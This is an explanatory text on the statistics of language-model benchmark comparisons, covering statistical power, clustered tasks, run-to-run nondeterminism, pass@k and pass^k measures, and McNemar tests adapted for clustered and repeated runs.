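*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned that the minimum detectable effect may be large for small test sets, so only large improvements can be detected. This is still a problem. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) tested whether a model answers questions about long videos better when software selects the frames than when the frames are evenly spaced. On the first 200 questions, 37 of which were discordant, selection improved accuracy by 3.5 points, below the minimum detectable effect of 8.5 points. On all 900 questions, the improvement was 1.2 points and not significant.

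Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full results. In 35.8% of them, the effect had the opposite sign from the effect on all 900 questions, and only 2.8% gave a significant result. In a subset with 37 discordant questions, a difference must be at least 6.5 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate a 1.2-point effect at least fivefold. Detecting a true effect of 1.2 points at the same rate of discordance would require about 10,000 questions.

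Even large benchmarks often have too few questions to separate similar models. Kotawala took five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. He compared each pair on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. He calls a comparison "unresolved" if the benchmark has fewer questions than the formula requires to detect a true difference as large as the displayed one. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved, including all seven with differences of 2 points or less. Every comparison with a difference above 5 points was resolved.

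Kotawala also looked at the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were unresolved. One pair differed by 0.08 points, with 1,449 discordant questions favoring one model and 1,439 favoring the other. Resolving that difference would take more than 2.7 million questions.

A difference can be significant but unresolved, because it is significant when *z* exceeds 1.96 but resolved only when *z* exceeds 2.80. For example, the models ranked eighth and ninth differed by 0.86 points with p = 0.007, but the pair is unresolved because the formula requires 13,086 questions. For a single comparison, the label therefore adds nothing to the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. It is mainly useful for showing how large a benchmark would have to be. An evaluator planning a study should put the smallest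 difference that matters into the formula, since a difference observed in a small sample may be far from the true one.

Pairing still reduces the number of questions needed. Across the 40 comparisons, the formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. This ratio is close to 1/(1 − ρ), so it is largest for models that succeed and fail on the same questions. Kotawala also checked the paired formula on real results by repeatedly drawing the prescribed number of questions for three of the comparisons. McNemar's test was significant in 80 to 83% of the draws, close to the intended 80%.

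These numbers apply to one planned comparison. An evaluator who tests many interventions needs a stricter cut-off for each to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. For 40 comparisons, dividing the cut-off by 40 (the Bonferroni correction) multiplies the required number of tasks by 2.11, which raises the unresolved count from 11 to 14. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they are significant also raises the false positive rate. A test that stays valid under repeated checking required about twice as many questions on MMLU-Pro.

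### Tasks that come in groups

The formula assumes independent tasks. Benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as coding problems from one repository or questions about one subject, and an intervention may help with most of a group or none of it. The *design effect* is the factor by which this inflates the variance of the estimated difference:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\,\text{ICC}.$$

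Here *m* is the average number of tasks per group, and ICC is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between the differences $d_i$ of two tasks from the same group. The ICC is 0 if tasks in the same group are no more alike than tasks in different groups, and 1 if they all change together. The evaluator multiplies the required number of tasks by the design effect, and has to divide the *z* statistic by the square root of the design effect when testing the results.

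Suppose an evaluation would need 110 tasks if they were independent, but the evaluator draws ten from each repository, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the evaluation needs 209 tasks from 21 repositories. Adding tasks from the same few repositories has limited value. With 11 repositories, no number of tasks per repository would provide as much information as 110 independent tasks.

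Only the correlation between the *differences* matters. All the tasks from a repository may be hard, but pairing cancels out this shared difficulty if the intervention's effect is no more similar within a repository than across repositories. Lin's benchmark has three questions per video, but allowing for this grouping increased the standard errors by at most 2%. *Qistas* assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two pairs made from the same template, which gives a design effect of 1.3.

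Large groups can have a large design effect even when the correlation is small. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups of about 859 questions each, the number of unresolved model pairs rose from four to six out of nine. The models ranked fourth and fifth differ by 6.6 points, and resolving that gap would take only 433 independent questions. But the gap is concentrated in certain subjects, so the intraclass correlation is 0.036, the design effect is 31.5, and the requirement rises to 13,621 questions. The *z* statistic falls from 14.6 to 2.6, so the difference is still significant but no longer resolved.

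These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 subjects. Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times and found five unresolved pairs in 45% of the samples and six in 55%. The count also depends on how the questions are grouped. It stayed at four with random groups but rose to nine when questions were grouped by difficulty.

Correcting for grouping by subject is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range, because the other model might do better on a different set. If the evaluator cares only about these 14 subjects, in these proportions, the choice of subjects adds no randomness and the correction overstates the uncertainty.

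### Detecting a small loss of accuracy

An evaluator who compresses a model usually wants to detect a loss much smaller than 10 points. Kübler and colleagues developed their method to detect such small losses. They tested compressed versions of Llama and Mistral models on six benchmarks with 25,282 examples in total.

They use the exact one-sided McNemar test. If *b* counts the examples that only the original model got right and *c* those that only the compressed model got right, the p-value is the probability that at least *b* of *b* + *c* fair coin flips come up heads. For the compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost 0.79 points, *b* was 1,241 and *c* was 1,042. An even split would have been about 1,141 each, and the p-value is 0.000017.

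A model's answers can also change even when the model stays the same. Kübler and colleagues ran the uncompressed Llama model a second time with the same command, at a setting that in theory makes it deterministic. The results flipped on 1.31% of examples, 163 in one direction and 168 in the other, with no significant loss of accuracy. The cause is rounding error, which depends on things like how the software groups requests. Changing the serving software or the hardware flipped the results on 2.4% to 2.8% of examples, again without a significant loss of accuracy.

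The number of flips is therefore a poor measure of lost accuracy. One compressed version flipped 8.7% of examples, but 1,095 went from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose slightly. The version with the 0.79-point loss flipped 9.0%, only a little more.

With several benchmarks, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine them. Kübler and colleagues propose three methods:

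- The pooled test adds up the discordant counts and treats all benchmarks as one large dataset. In their simulations, it had the most power when every benchmark got slightly worse.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its chance variation and compares it with the largest drop that simulations produce when there is no real loss. It had the most power when only one benchmark got worse.
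- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values by adding up their logarithms. Its power was between that of the other two in both situations.

The three methods can give different results. For one compressed Llama model, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the max-drop and Fisher p-values were both about 0.013. Much of the evidence came from a single science benchmark with 21 discordant examples, of which the original model answered 17 correctly and the compressed model 4. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This could raise the false positive rate to 15%, though it stayed lower in their simulations. An evaluator who needs a firm 5% limit can instead require at least one of the p-values to be below 0.05/3.

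Examples on which both versions always agree cost money without helping the test. Kübler and colleagues therefore ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and removed 5,604 examples that it always got right or always got wrong. Their shortened dataset of 6,807 examples kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips for the version with the 0.79-point loss. (The counts don't quite add up, since removing 5,604 examples from MMLU-Pro's 12,032 leaves 6,428.) The shortened dataset exaggerates the drop in accuracy, because the net loss is nearly the same but there are fewer examples.

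This shortcut is risky for interventions that could give the model new abilities. In the worked example, the baseline failed task 4 in all five runs, and the model passed it every time with the tool. Removing the tasks where the baseline result never changed would discard tasks 3 and 4, which contribute half of the tool's net gain.

### When is a one-sided test justified?

A one-sided test requires about 21% fewer tasks, because the cut-off for *z* falls from 1.96 to 1.645. The 228 tasks in the earlier example become 180, and the 110 become 87. But *Failing the Future* notes that a difference in the other direction then can't count as significant, however extreme it is.

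Statisticians disagree about when a one-sided test is acceptable. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* argues that it is the consistent choice when theory predicts the direction of an effect. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* requires instead that only one direction be important or meaningful. The second condition seems better for language models, because predictions about interventions are often wrong. It permits a one-sided test for a compressed model, which the evaluator would release whether it matched or beat the original, but not for a new tool or prompt.

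A one-sided test for improvement can miss harm. In one of Lin's experiments, a model answered questions about videos with a transcript of the soundtrack added after the question. On one set of 200 clips, the transcript lowered accuracy from 91% to 81%. It corrected 2 answers and made 22 correct answers wrong. The two-sided p-value is below 0.0001. A researcher might have chosen a one-sided test because a transcript seems likely to help, but that test would have given a p-value of almost exactly 1 and led to the same conclusion as for a useless transcript, that there was no significant improvement.

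## What changes when every task is run several times?

The calculations so far have used one run per task and condition. If the evaluator in the worked example had kept only the second run instead of the first, the table would have looked like this:

| | Passed with the tool | Failed with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at baseline | *a* = 3 (tasks 9, 11 and 12) | *b* = 0 | 3 |
| Failed at baseline | *c* = 6 (tasks 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10) | *d* = 3 (tasks 1, 2 and 7) | 9 |
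| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

In run 2, the tool seemed to raise accuracy by 50 percentage points, with an exact p-value of 2/2⁶ = 0.031. In run 1, the gain was 25 points and p was 0.375. The model, the tasks and the tool were the same in both runs, so chance alone made the second result significant. In the other three runs, the gain averaged only 8 points. An evaluator who had stopped after run 2 and reported that run's result would have given an effect two and a half times the 20-point average over all five runs.

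McNemar's test allows for this noise, but evaluators are tempted to repeat a disappointing comparison because of it. Running the comparison twice and reporting the smaller p-value can raise the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 10%.

### Why the same model passes a task and then fails it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The *temperature* *T* controls how random the draw is:

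$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, a setting many evaluators use to try to prevent this. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

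Rounding causes these differences. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores on a busy server than on an idle one.

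Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another setup, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups was 9 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24, a mathematics competition, but only 1 point on the 500 problems of another mathematics benchmark. Computing with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

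Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions partly to parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines disputes this because it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. It attributes the changing order to batch size instead. Its modified software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, made all 1,000 Feynman texts identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. Evaluators who reach a model through a company's servers usually can't install either version.

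Even if a model's output were reproducible, one run per task wouldn't be enough, because a trivial rewording of the task might have changed the answer. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't show this, since five identical runs contain no more information than one.

Agents also vary between runs because they work in many steps, and each step depends on everything before it. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right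 place and passed.

The agent's surroundings can also change. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audits a benchmark of command-line tasks, and one defect it lists is that environments drift as the outside software they depend on changes after release. Time limits also add noise, because an agent that normally finishes just in time may fail when the machine is slow. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the benchmark's developers recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for each task, and they report fewer timeouts and less measurement noise.

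Temperature zero may not reduce the variation. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's total score had a standard deviation between runs of 0.7 points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 points at zero. Another agent performed much worse at zero, solving 20.4% of tasks compared with 31.4% at a temperature of 1. It seems best to test a model at the temperature people will use.

### How often repeated runs disagree

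A model's total score can stay the same across runs even when many of its answers to individual tasks change. *CrossProjection* (2026), which tests whether models can relate different views of a building, asked each model the same 96 questions twice. One model got 46 questions right in each round, but 10 of its answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) repeated most of its experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 four times on 500 software tasks. The totals for the run reported in the main text were never more than 0.9 points from the average of the four. But results on individual tasks varied. On one measure, whether the model wrote a faithful specification of what the code should do, it passed 72.2% of tasks at least once but only 23.6% every time, so nearly half had mixed results. The three improvements found in the main comparisons kept the same sign in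 all four repetitions.

The share of tasks that a model passes on some runs and fails on others varies widely between benchmarks. When GPT-5.1 attempted the 200 questions of *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) four times with a chemistry simulator, 59% of the questions had mixed results. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests the use of particle physics software, ten models ran 28 tasks five times. Results were mixed for 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task (17.5%), but no model's total varied by more than three tasks between runs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed when models repeated school mathematics problems at temperature zero, which is close to what Kübler and colleagues found in their plain rerun.

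These percentages aren't directly comparable, since five runs give a task's result more chances to change than two. They also depend on how hard the tasks are for the model. If a model passes a task with probability π, two runs disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), which is 50% when π is one half but only about 2% when π is 99%. A benchmark will therefore look stable if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task.

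Total scores can still vary enough between runs to mislead. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 setups ten times and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs. They warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found much less variation, with gaps of 0.2 to 1.6 points and the same ranking of models in every run.

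### A retest with almost the same total

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* shows how such instability affects a comparison with and without an intervention. The researchers gave models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, and recorded whether the model rejected each one. They compared prompts with exact McNemar tests and also ran the ordinary prompt a second time on two models.

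Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible problems about spinning disks in the first run and 8 in the second, and McNemar's test gave p = 1. Yet 7 of the 18 verdicts changed between the runs, four from rejection to acceptance and three from acceptance to rejection. When the researchers gave the model a Python tool, 7 verdicts again changed, with four rejections gained and three lost. An ordinary rerun had changed just as many, so the number of changed verdicts alone doesn't show that the tool altered the model's judgment.

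The pattern was clearer with a different intervention, a prompt that promised a large penalty for wrong answers. Nine verdicts changed, all from acceptance to rejection. The exact p-value was 0.004, but it rose to 0.14 after correction for the 40 tests in that part of the study.

The answers that changed between runs were concentrated in particular problems. On the 38 solvable problems, neither retested model raised a false alarm in either run. Opus 5 was apparently almost as likely to give one answer as the other on some of the impossible disks, but very unlikely to call a solvable one impossible.

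Nine days after the first run, the researchers used the ordinary prompt on the same disks again, and Opus 5 rejected 13 of the 18. This could also be chance, but they could not rule out a change in how the company was serving the model. They therefore based their conclusions about answer formats on conditions they had started at the same time. Evaluators can take the same precaution by alternating baseline and intervention runs.

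### From an outcome to a probability

The same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so whether it passes has no fixed answer. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, therefore takes as its null hypothesis that the original and changed prompts produce the same distribution of outputs. For a task scored pass or fail, one number describes that distribution, the probability $\pi_i$ that the model passes task *i* under a given condition. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, likewise assumes an underlying probability for each question, and its simulations represent a model as a set of biased coins.

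If the model passes $s_i$ of $K$ runs, its pass rate $s_i/K$ estimates this probability with a standard error of $\sqrt{\pi_i(1-\pi_i)/K}$. For a task that the model passes half of the time, five runs give a standard error of 22 percentage points. A model that passes a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so Tasks 1 and 2 of the worked example may be difficult for the model rather than impossible.

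Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian estimate that takes this into account. With no prior information, the estimate for a task with *s* passes in *K* runs is (*s* + 1)/(*K* + 2), which gives 14% for no passes in five runs and 86% for five. Averaged over the tasks, it ranks models in the same order as the plain pass rate, so the choice between them matters more for judging a single task than for comparing models.

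With five runs in each condition, a task's pass rate can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The baseline and tool pass rates can therefore combine in 36 ways, but McNemar's table has only four cells, one for each combination of pass and fail. Task 5, for example, rose from 0.2 at baseline to 0.8 with the tool, which fits neither "failed at baseline, passed with the tool" nor "passed in both".

### Turning pass rates back into pass or fail

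An evaluator can make the data fit McNemar's table by choosing a rule that converts each set of five runs into one outcome. These are the results for the worked example, with the single runs for comparison:

| Rule for passing a task | Baseline | With the tool | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes run 1 | 5 | 8 | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7 | 0.375 |
| Passes run 2 | 3 | 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | none | 0.031 |
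| Passes most of the five runs | 5 | 8 | 4, 5, 6 | none | 0.25 |
| Passes at least one of the five | 8 | 10 | 3, 4 | none | 0.5 |
| Passes all five | 2 | 5 | 4, 6, 9 | none | 0.25 |

McNemar's test is valid with any of these rules. Each task still contributes one pair of outcomes. If the tool doesn't change a task's probability of passing, it doesn't change the probability of passing three, one or five runs out of five either, so discordant tasks are still equally likely to favor either condition.

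But the rules measure different things. The majority rule tests whether the tool turns tasks that the model usually fails into tasks that it usually passes. It filters out some of the noise, since a model with an 80% chance of passing each run has a 94% chance of passing at least three of five. It doesn't help with a task that the model passes half of the time, because the majority is then equally likely to be a pass or a fail. An odd number of runs avoids ties.

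Every rule also discards information. Task 3 went from no passes to one and task 4 from none to five, but each counts as one gained task under the "at least one" rule. Task 5 improved from one pass to four, which counts as a gain only under the majority rule. Tasks 7 and 10 each passed one fewer run with the tool, and neither decline counts under any of the three rules that use all five runs.

The loss of information lowers the power of the test. The last three rows of the table use five times as much data as the first two, but each has only two or three discordant tasks. The exact test can't give a significant result with fewer than six.

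As with the versions of McNemar's test, the evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results.

### At least one pass, or a pass every time?

Researchers have general names for the last two rules in the table. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. An evaluator with *K* runs per task can estimate both for any *k* up to *K*, by working out what share of the possible selections of *k* runs would meet the requirement. Bjarnason and colleagues give the formulas, which in the notation used here are

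$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{K-s_i}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\binom{s_i}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}.$$

At baseline, the model passed task 7 in two of five runs. Of the 10 possible pairs of runs, three contain no pass and one contains two passes, so the task contributes 0.7 to pass@2 and 0.1 to pass^2. For *k* = 1, both formulas reduce to the average pass rate.

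| Measure | Baseline | With the tool | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@5 (at least one of five) | 66.7% | 83.3% | +16.7 |
| pass@2 (at least one of two) | 53.3% | 71.7% | +18.3 |
| Average pass rate | 41.7% | 61.7% | +20.0 |
| pass^2 (both of two) | 30.0% | 51.7% | +21.7 |
| pass^5 (all five) | 16.7% | 41.7% | +25.0 |

In the worked example, the tool improves every measure, but an intervention can also improve one measure and worsen another. Suppose a model passes each of two tasks half of the time, and a new prompt makes it always pass one and always fail the other. The average pass rate stays at 50%, but pass@5 falls from 97% to 50% and pass^5 rises from 3% to 50%.

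Which measure to use depends on how the model's output is used. pass@k suits a user who can try repeatedly and easily recognize a success, such as a programmer with a good set of automatic tests or a mathematician with a proof checker. Extra attempts help little if the user can't tell good answers from bad ones. pass^k suits a system that has to work every time without supervision, such as an agent that handles refunds or a model whose output goes straight into another program. The average pass rate suits a user who asks once and takes the answer.

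These measures differ widely for real models. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had an average pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A retailer who needs all five runs to succeed and a researcher who needs only one success could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about this agent.

Rankings can change as well. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, ran 16 models five times on 100 programming problems. With the more detailed of their two prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.8%. But Gemini passed all five runs on only 36% of the problems, compared with 43% for Claude. The gap between the two measures is largest for mid-range models because they pass many problems only some of the time. Qwen-Turbo, a weaker model, had a gap of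 2.4 points because it passed most problems on every run or on none.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their two prompts under the all-runs rule, using the exact McNemar test on whether a model passed all five runs of each problem. They found no significant difference for any model. They note that the test had less than 20% power to detect a difference of 4 points, even though each comparison used 1,000 runs.

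Estimates of pass@k are also unstable when *k* is close to the number of runs. Hariri and colleagues found that rankings based on pass@k took more runs to stabilize than rankings based on the average pass rate. With five runs, pass@5 is a single yes or no for each task, and one lucky run can make it a yes. An evaluator who needs pass@5 should therefore run each task more than five times. The estimate for each task is then usually a fraction, so McNemar's test no longer applies to it.

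## Can repeated runs be pooled into one McNemar table?

Turning five runs into one outcome per task keeps McNemar's test valid but discards much of the data. Pooling every run into one table keeps the data but violates the test's assumption that the pairs are independent. In the worked example, the evaluator would match baseline run 1 with tool run 1, run 2 with run 2 and so on, producing 60 pairs from only 12 tasks. The matching is also arbitrary, because nothing but the task links the two runs in a pair. Every version of the test gives a p-value below 0.05 for this table, but those p-values are unreliable because they treat the 60 pairs as independent.

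### The order of the runs changes the p-value

The model passed task 8 in three of five runs in each condition. If the passes fall on the same run numbers in both conditions, the task produces no discordant pairs. If they overlap as little as possible, it produces four, two in each direction. Neither arrangement is more correct, because the runs have no natural partners. Reordering the runs within every task gives these two extremes:

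| | Passes overlap as much as possible | Passes overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in both conditions | 23 | 18 |
| Passed only at baseline (*b*) | 2 | 7 |
| Passed only with the tool (*c*) | 14 | 19 |
| Failed in both conditions | 21 | 16 |
| Exact p | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| Mid-p | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Chi-square p | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| Corrected chi-square p | 0.006 | 0.031 |

The surplus *c* − *b* is always 12, because it is the difference between 37 passes and 25. The p-value also depends on *b* + *c*, which varies from 16 to 26. An evaluator who got 0.029 could renumber the runs and report 0.004 without running the model again.

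Matching by run number also leaves some runs unpaired when the conditions have different numbers of runs, as they did for some tasks in the study by Kang and colleagues.

### Does a shared random seed make the pairs real?

Giving run 3 the same random seed in both conditions does not make the two runs a real pair. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, but the intervention changes the model's context and therefore the probabilities of the next token. Once the two runs pick different tokens, their texts diverge. The 200th random number is then used for a different choice in each text, so a draw that helps one run may not help the other.

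Sharing randomness can reduce the number of samples needed when the two setups are very similar. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave pairs of models the same random numbers and a sampling method that tends to turn similar probabilities into the same token. They tested this mostly on questions with very short answers, such as a single letter. For two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, shared randomness cut the number of samples needed for a given precision by 40% on one set of computer science questions. For the most similar models, the reduction reached 75%. For very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated, so sharing randomness made no difference.

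These experiments compared different models on the same prompt, so it is unclear how well their results would apply to one model with and without a tool. If the tool adds several steps to each attempt, the attempts with and without it probably have little in common. The method also requires control over the sampling software, and the rounding errors that make reruns differ at temperature zero can break the match between paired runs.

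An evaluator can check whether shared seeds worked by counting the discordant pairs. In the worked example, random matching would give 21 on average. If matching by seed gave clearly fewer, the two runs in each pair would have something in common. But even perfect pairing wouldn't make the five pairs from one task independent of each other. It would reduce the chance variation between runs, which would make the five differences *more* alike.

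### Sixty pairs are not sixty tasks

The tool raised the number of passes on task 4 from zero to five, which adds five pairs in its favor to the pooled table no matter how the runs are matched. These pairs are good evidence that the tool helps with task 4, but much weaker evidence about whether it would help with a thirteenth task, because all five reflect whatever makes task 4 suit the tool.

Counting repeated runs of a task as if they were separate tasks is called *pseudoreplication*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, borrows the more specific term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" from Hurlbert, who used it for pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as independent replicates. It also cites Miller's warning that a language model's several answers to one question are not independent draws. Miller recommends averaging the answers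 to each question and computing the standard error from those averages.

Ignoring this in the worked example considerably understates the uncertainty. The intraclass correlation between run pairs from the same task is about 0.336, regardless of how the runs are matched. With five pairs per task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.336 = 2.34, so the 60 pairs carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. The standard error of the 20-point gain is 11.3 points instead of the 7.4 an analyst would get by treating the pairs as independent. A test on the 12 per-task changes in pass rate gives a p-value of about 0.10.

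If the tool had no average effect over the whole population of tasks, but its effect varied from task to task as much as it does here, a pooled test with a 0.05 cut-off would give a significant result about 20% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues show the problem with the extreme case of a model that gives identical results on every rerun. The reruns would add no information, but *b* and *c* would grow with each one. Five identical copies of run 1 from the worked example would turn its split of 1 to 4 into 5 to 20, and the exact p-value would fall from 0.375 to 0.004. Ten copies would give a p-value of 0.00002.

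Counting repeated runs as independent pairs can also lead researchers to plan too small a study. Twelve tasks with five runs each produce 60 pairs, but they are not an adequate substitute for the roughly 62 separate tasks needed to detect a 20-point difference. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing sample sizes on the number of statistically independent units rather than the raw count of responses.

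### When the claim is about these tasks alone

Pooling overstates the evidence about *new* tasks. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the tool changes anything on these 12 tasks can treat the tasks as fixed and the runs of each task as independent attempts. If the tool didn't change the model's chance of passing each task, a discordant pair on any task would be equally likely to favor either condition. The exact test on the pooled table would then keep its false positive rate at or below 5%, provided the evaluator decided how to pair the runs before seeing the results.

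So the pooled p-values do support the narrow claim that the tool changed the model's chances on at least some of these 12 tasks. This also fits the case of the identical reruns. If the model gave the same results on every rerun, the tool would certainly have changed the results on tasks 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, but it would still be unclear whether it helps in general.

The arbitrary matching remains a problem even for the narrow claim. A test *stratified* by task is better. It compares each task's five baseline runs with its five tool runs as two groups, then combines the results across tasks. Whichever test the evaluator uses, the write-up should say that the result applies only to these tasks, because most readers will take "The tool improves performance (p = 0.004)" as a claim about tasks in general.

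### McNemar tests for clustered pairs

Medical researchers met this problem long before anyone evaluated language models. A study may compare two scans of several glands in each patient, or two treatments on several teeth. The patient is then a *cluster* of related pairs, as a task is a cluster of run pairs. Three corrections of McNemar's test are common:

- Eliasziw and Donner (1991) shrink McNemar's statistic according to an estimate of the correlation within clusters. Their starting point still contains *b* + *c*, so the result may depend on how the runs are matched.
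- Obuchowski (1998) compares the two overall success rates, using a variance calculated from the totals for each cluster.
- Durkalski and colleagues (2003) give every cluster equal weight and use only its net difference.

McCarthy (2007), in *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data*, sets out the last two in full. Let $b_i$ and $c_i$ be the discordant counts for task *i*, and $K_i$ its number of run pairs. Durkalski's statistic is

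$$\chi^2_D = \frac{\left[\sum_i (c_i - b_i)/K_i\right]^2}{\sum_i \left[(c_i - b_i)/K_i\right]^2},$$

which approximately follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the intervention has no effect. When every task has the same number of runs, $K_i$ cancels out. The net differences for the 12 tasks are 0, 0, 1, 5, 3, 4, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0. They sum to 12, and their squares sum to 54, so

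$$\chi^2_D = \frac{12^2}{54} = \frac{144}{54} = 2.67, \qquad p = 0.10.$$

The order of the runs no longer matters, because $c_i - b_i$ is the number of passes with the tool minus the number at baseline. The formula also accounts for correlation between runs of the same task. Task 4 adds 5 to the sum in the numerator but 25 to the denominator, whereas five unrelated tasks that each gained one pass would add only 5 to the denominator. Tasks 4, 5 and 6 supply 50 of the denominator's total of 54. With one run per task, every net difference is 1, 0 or −1, so the denominator becomes *b* + *c* and the formula is McNemar's original statistic.

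With equal numbers of runs, Obuchowski's statistic differs from Durkalski's only by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*. In the worked example, Obuchowski's statistic is 2.44 (p = 0.12).

The two tests differ more when clusters vary in size. In McCarthy's example, 21 patients had 51 glands between them, and each gland had two kinds of scan. The first scan was correct for 40 glands and the second for 46. Only the first was correct for one gland, and only the second for seven. Plain McNemar gives p = 0.034, Obuchowski's test 0.090 and Durkalski's 0.128. Only plain McNemar, which ignores clustering, gives a significant result, because two patients account for four of those seven glands.

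McCarthy says in his introduction that Durkalski's test assumes a constant correlation within clusters. This seems to be a mistake, since the formula contains no correlation and he later says that the method avoids such assumptions. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* (Melnikova, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives the same formula. They compared the answers of 33 patients with those of a relative. They treated each patient's questions on a topic as one cluster, because the plain McNemar test could have underestimated the standard error.

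Yang, Sun and Hardin (2010), in *A note on the tests for clustered matched-pair binary data*, used simulations to compare the Obuchowski and Durkalski tests with their own modified Obuchowski test. The original Obuchowski test was the most conservative. They recommend the modified test when clusters are equal in size, as they usually are with repeated runs. When cluster sizes vary, they suggest Durkalski's test for fewer than about 50 clusters and the modified test for more. An R package by Gopstein (2018), *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Clustered Matched Pair Data*, includes four tests, including these three, and uses the modified test by default.

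Cases can be clustered by who judged them, as well as by patient or task. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* uses Obuchowski's test with clusters of cases that the same pair of readers had judged.

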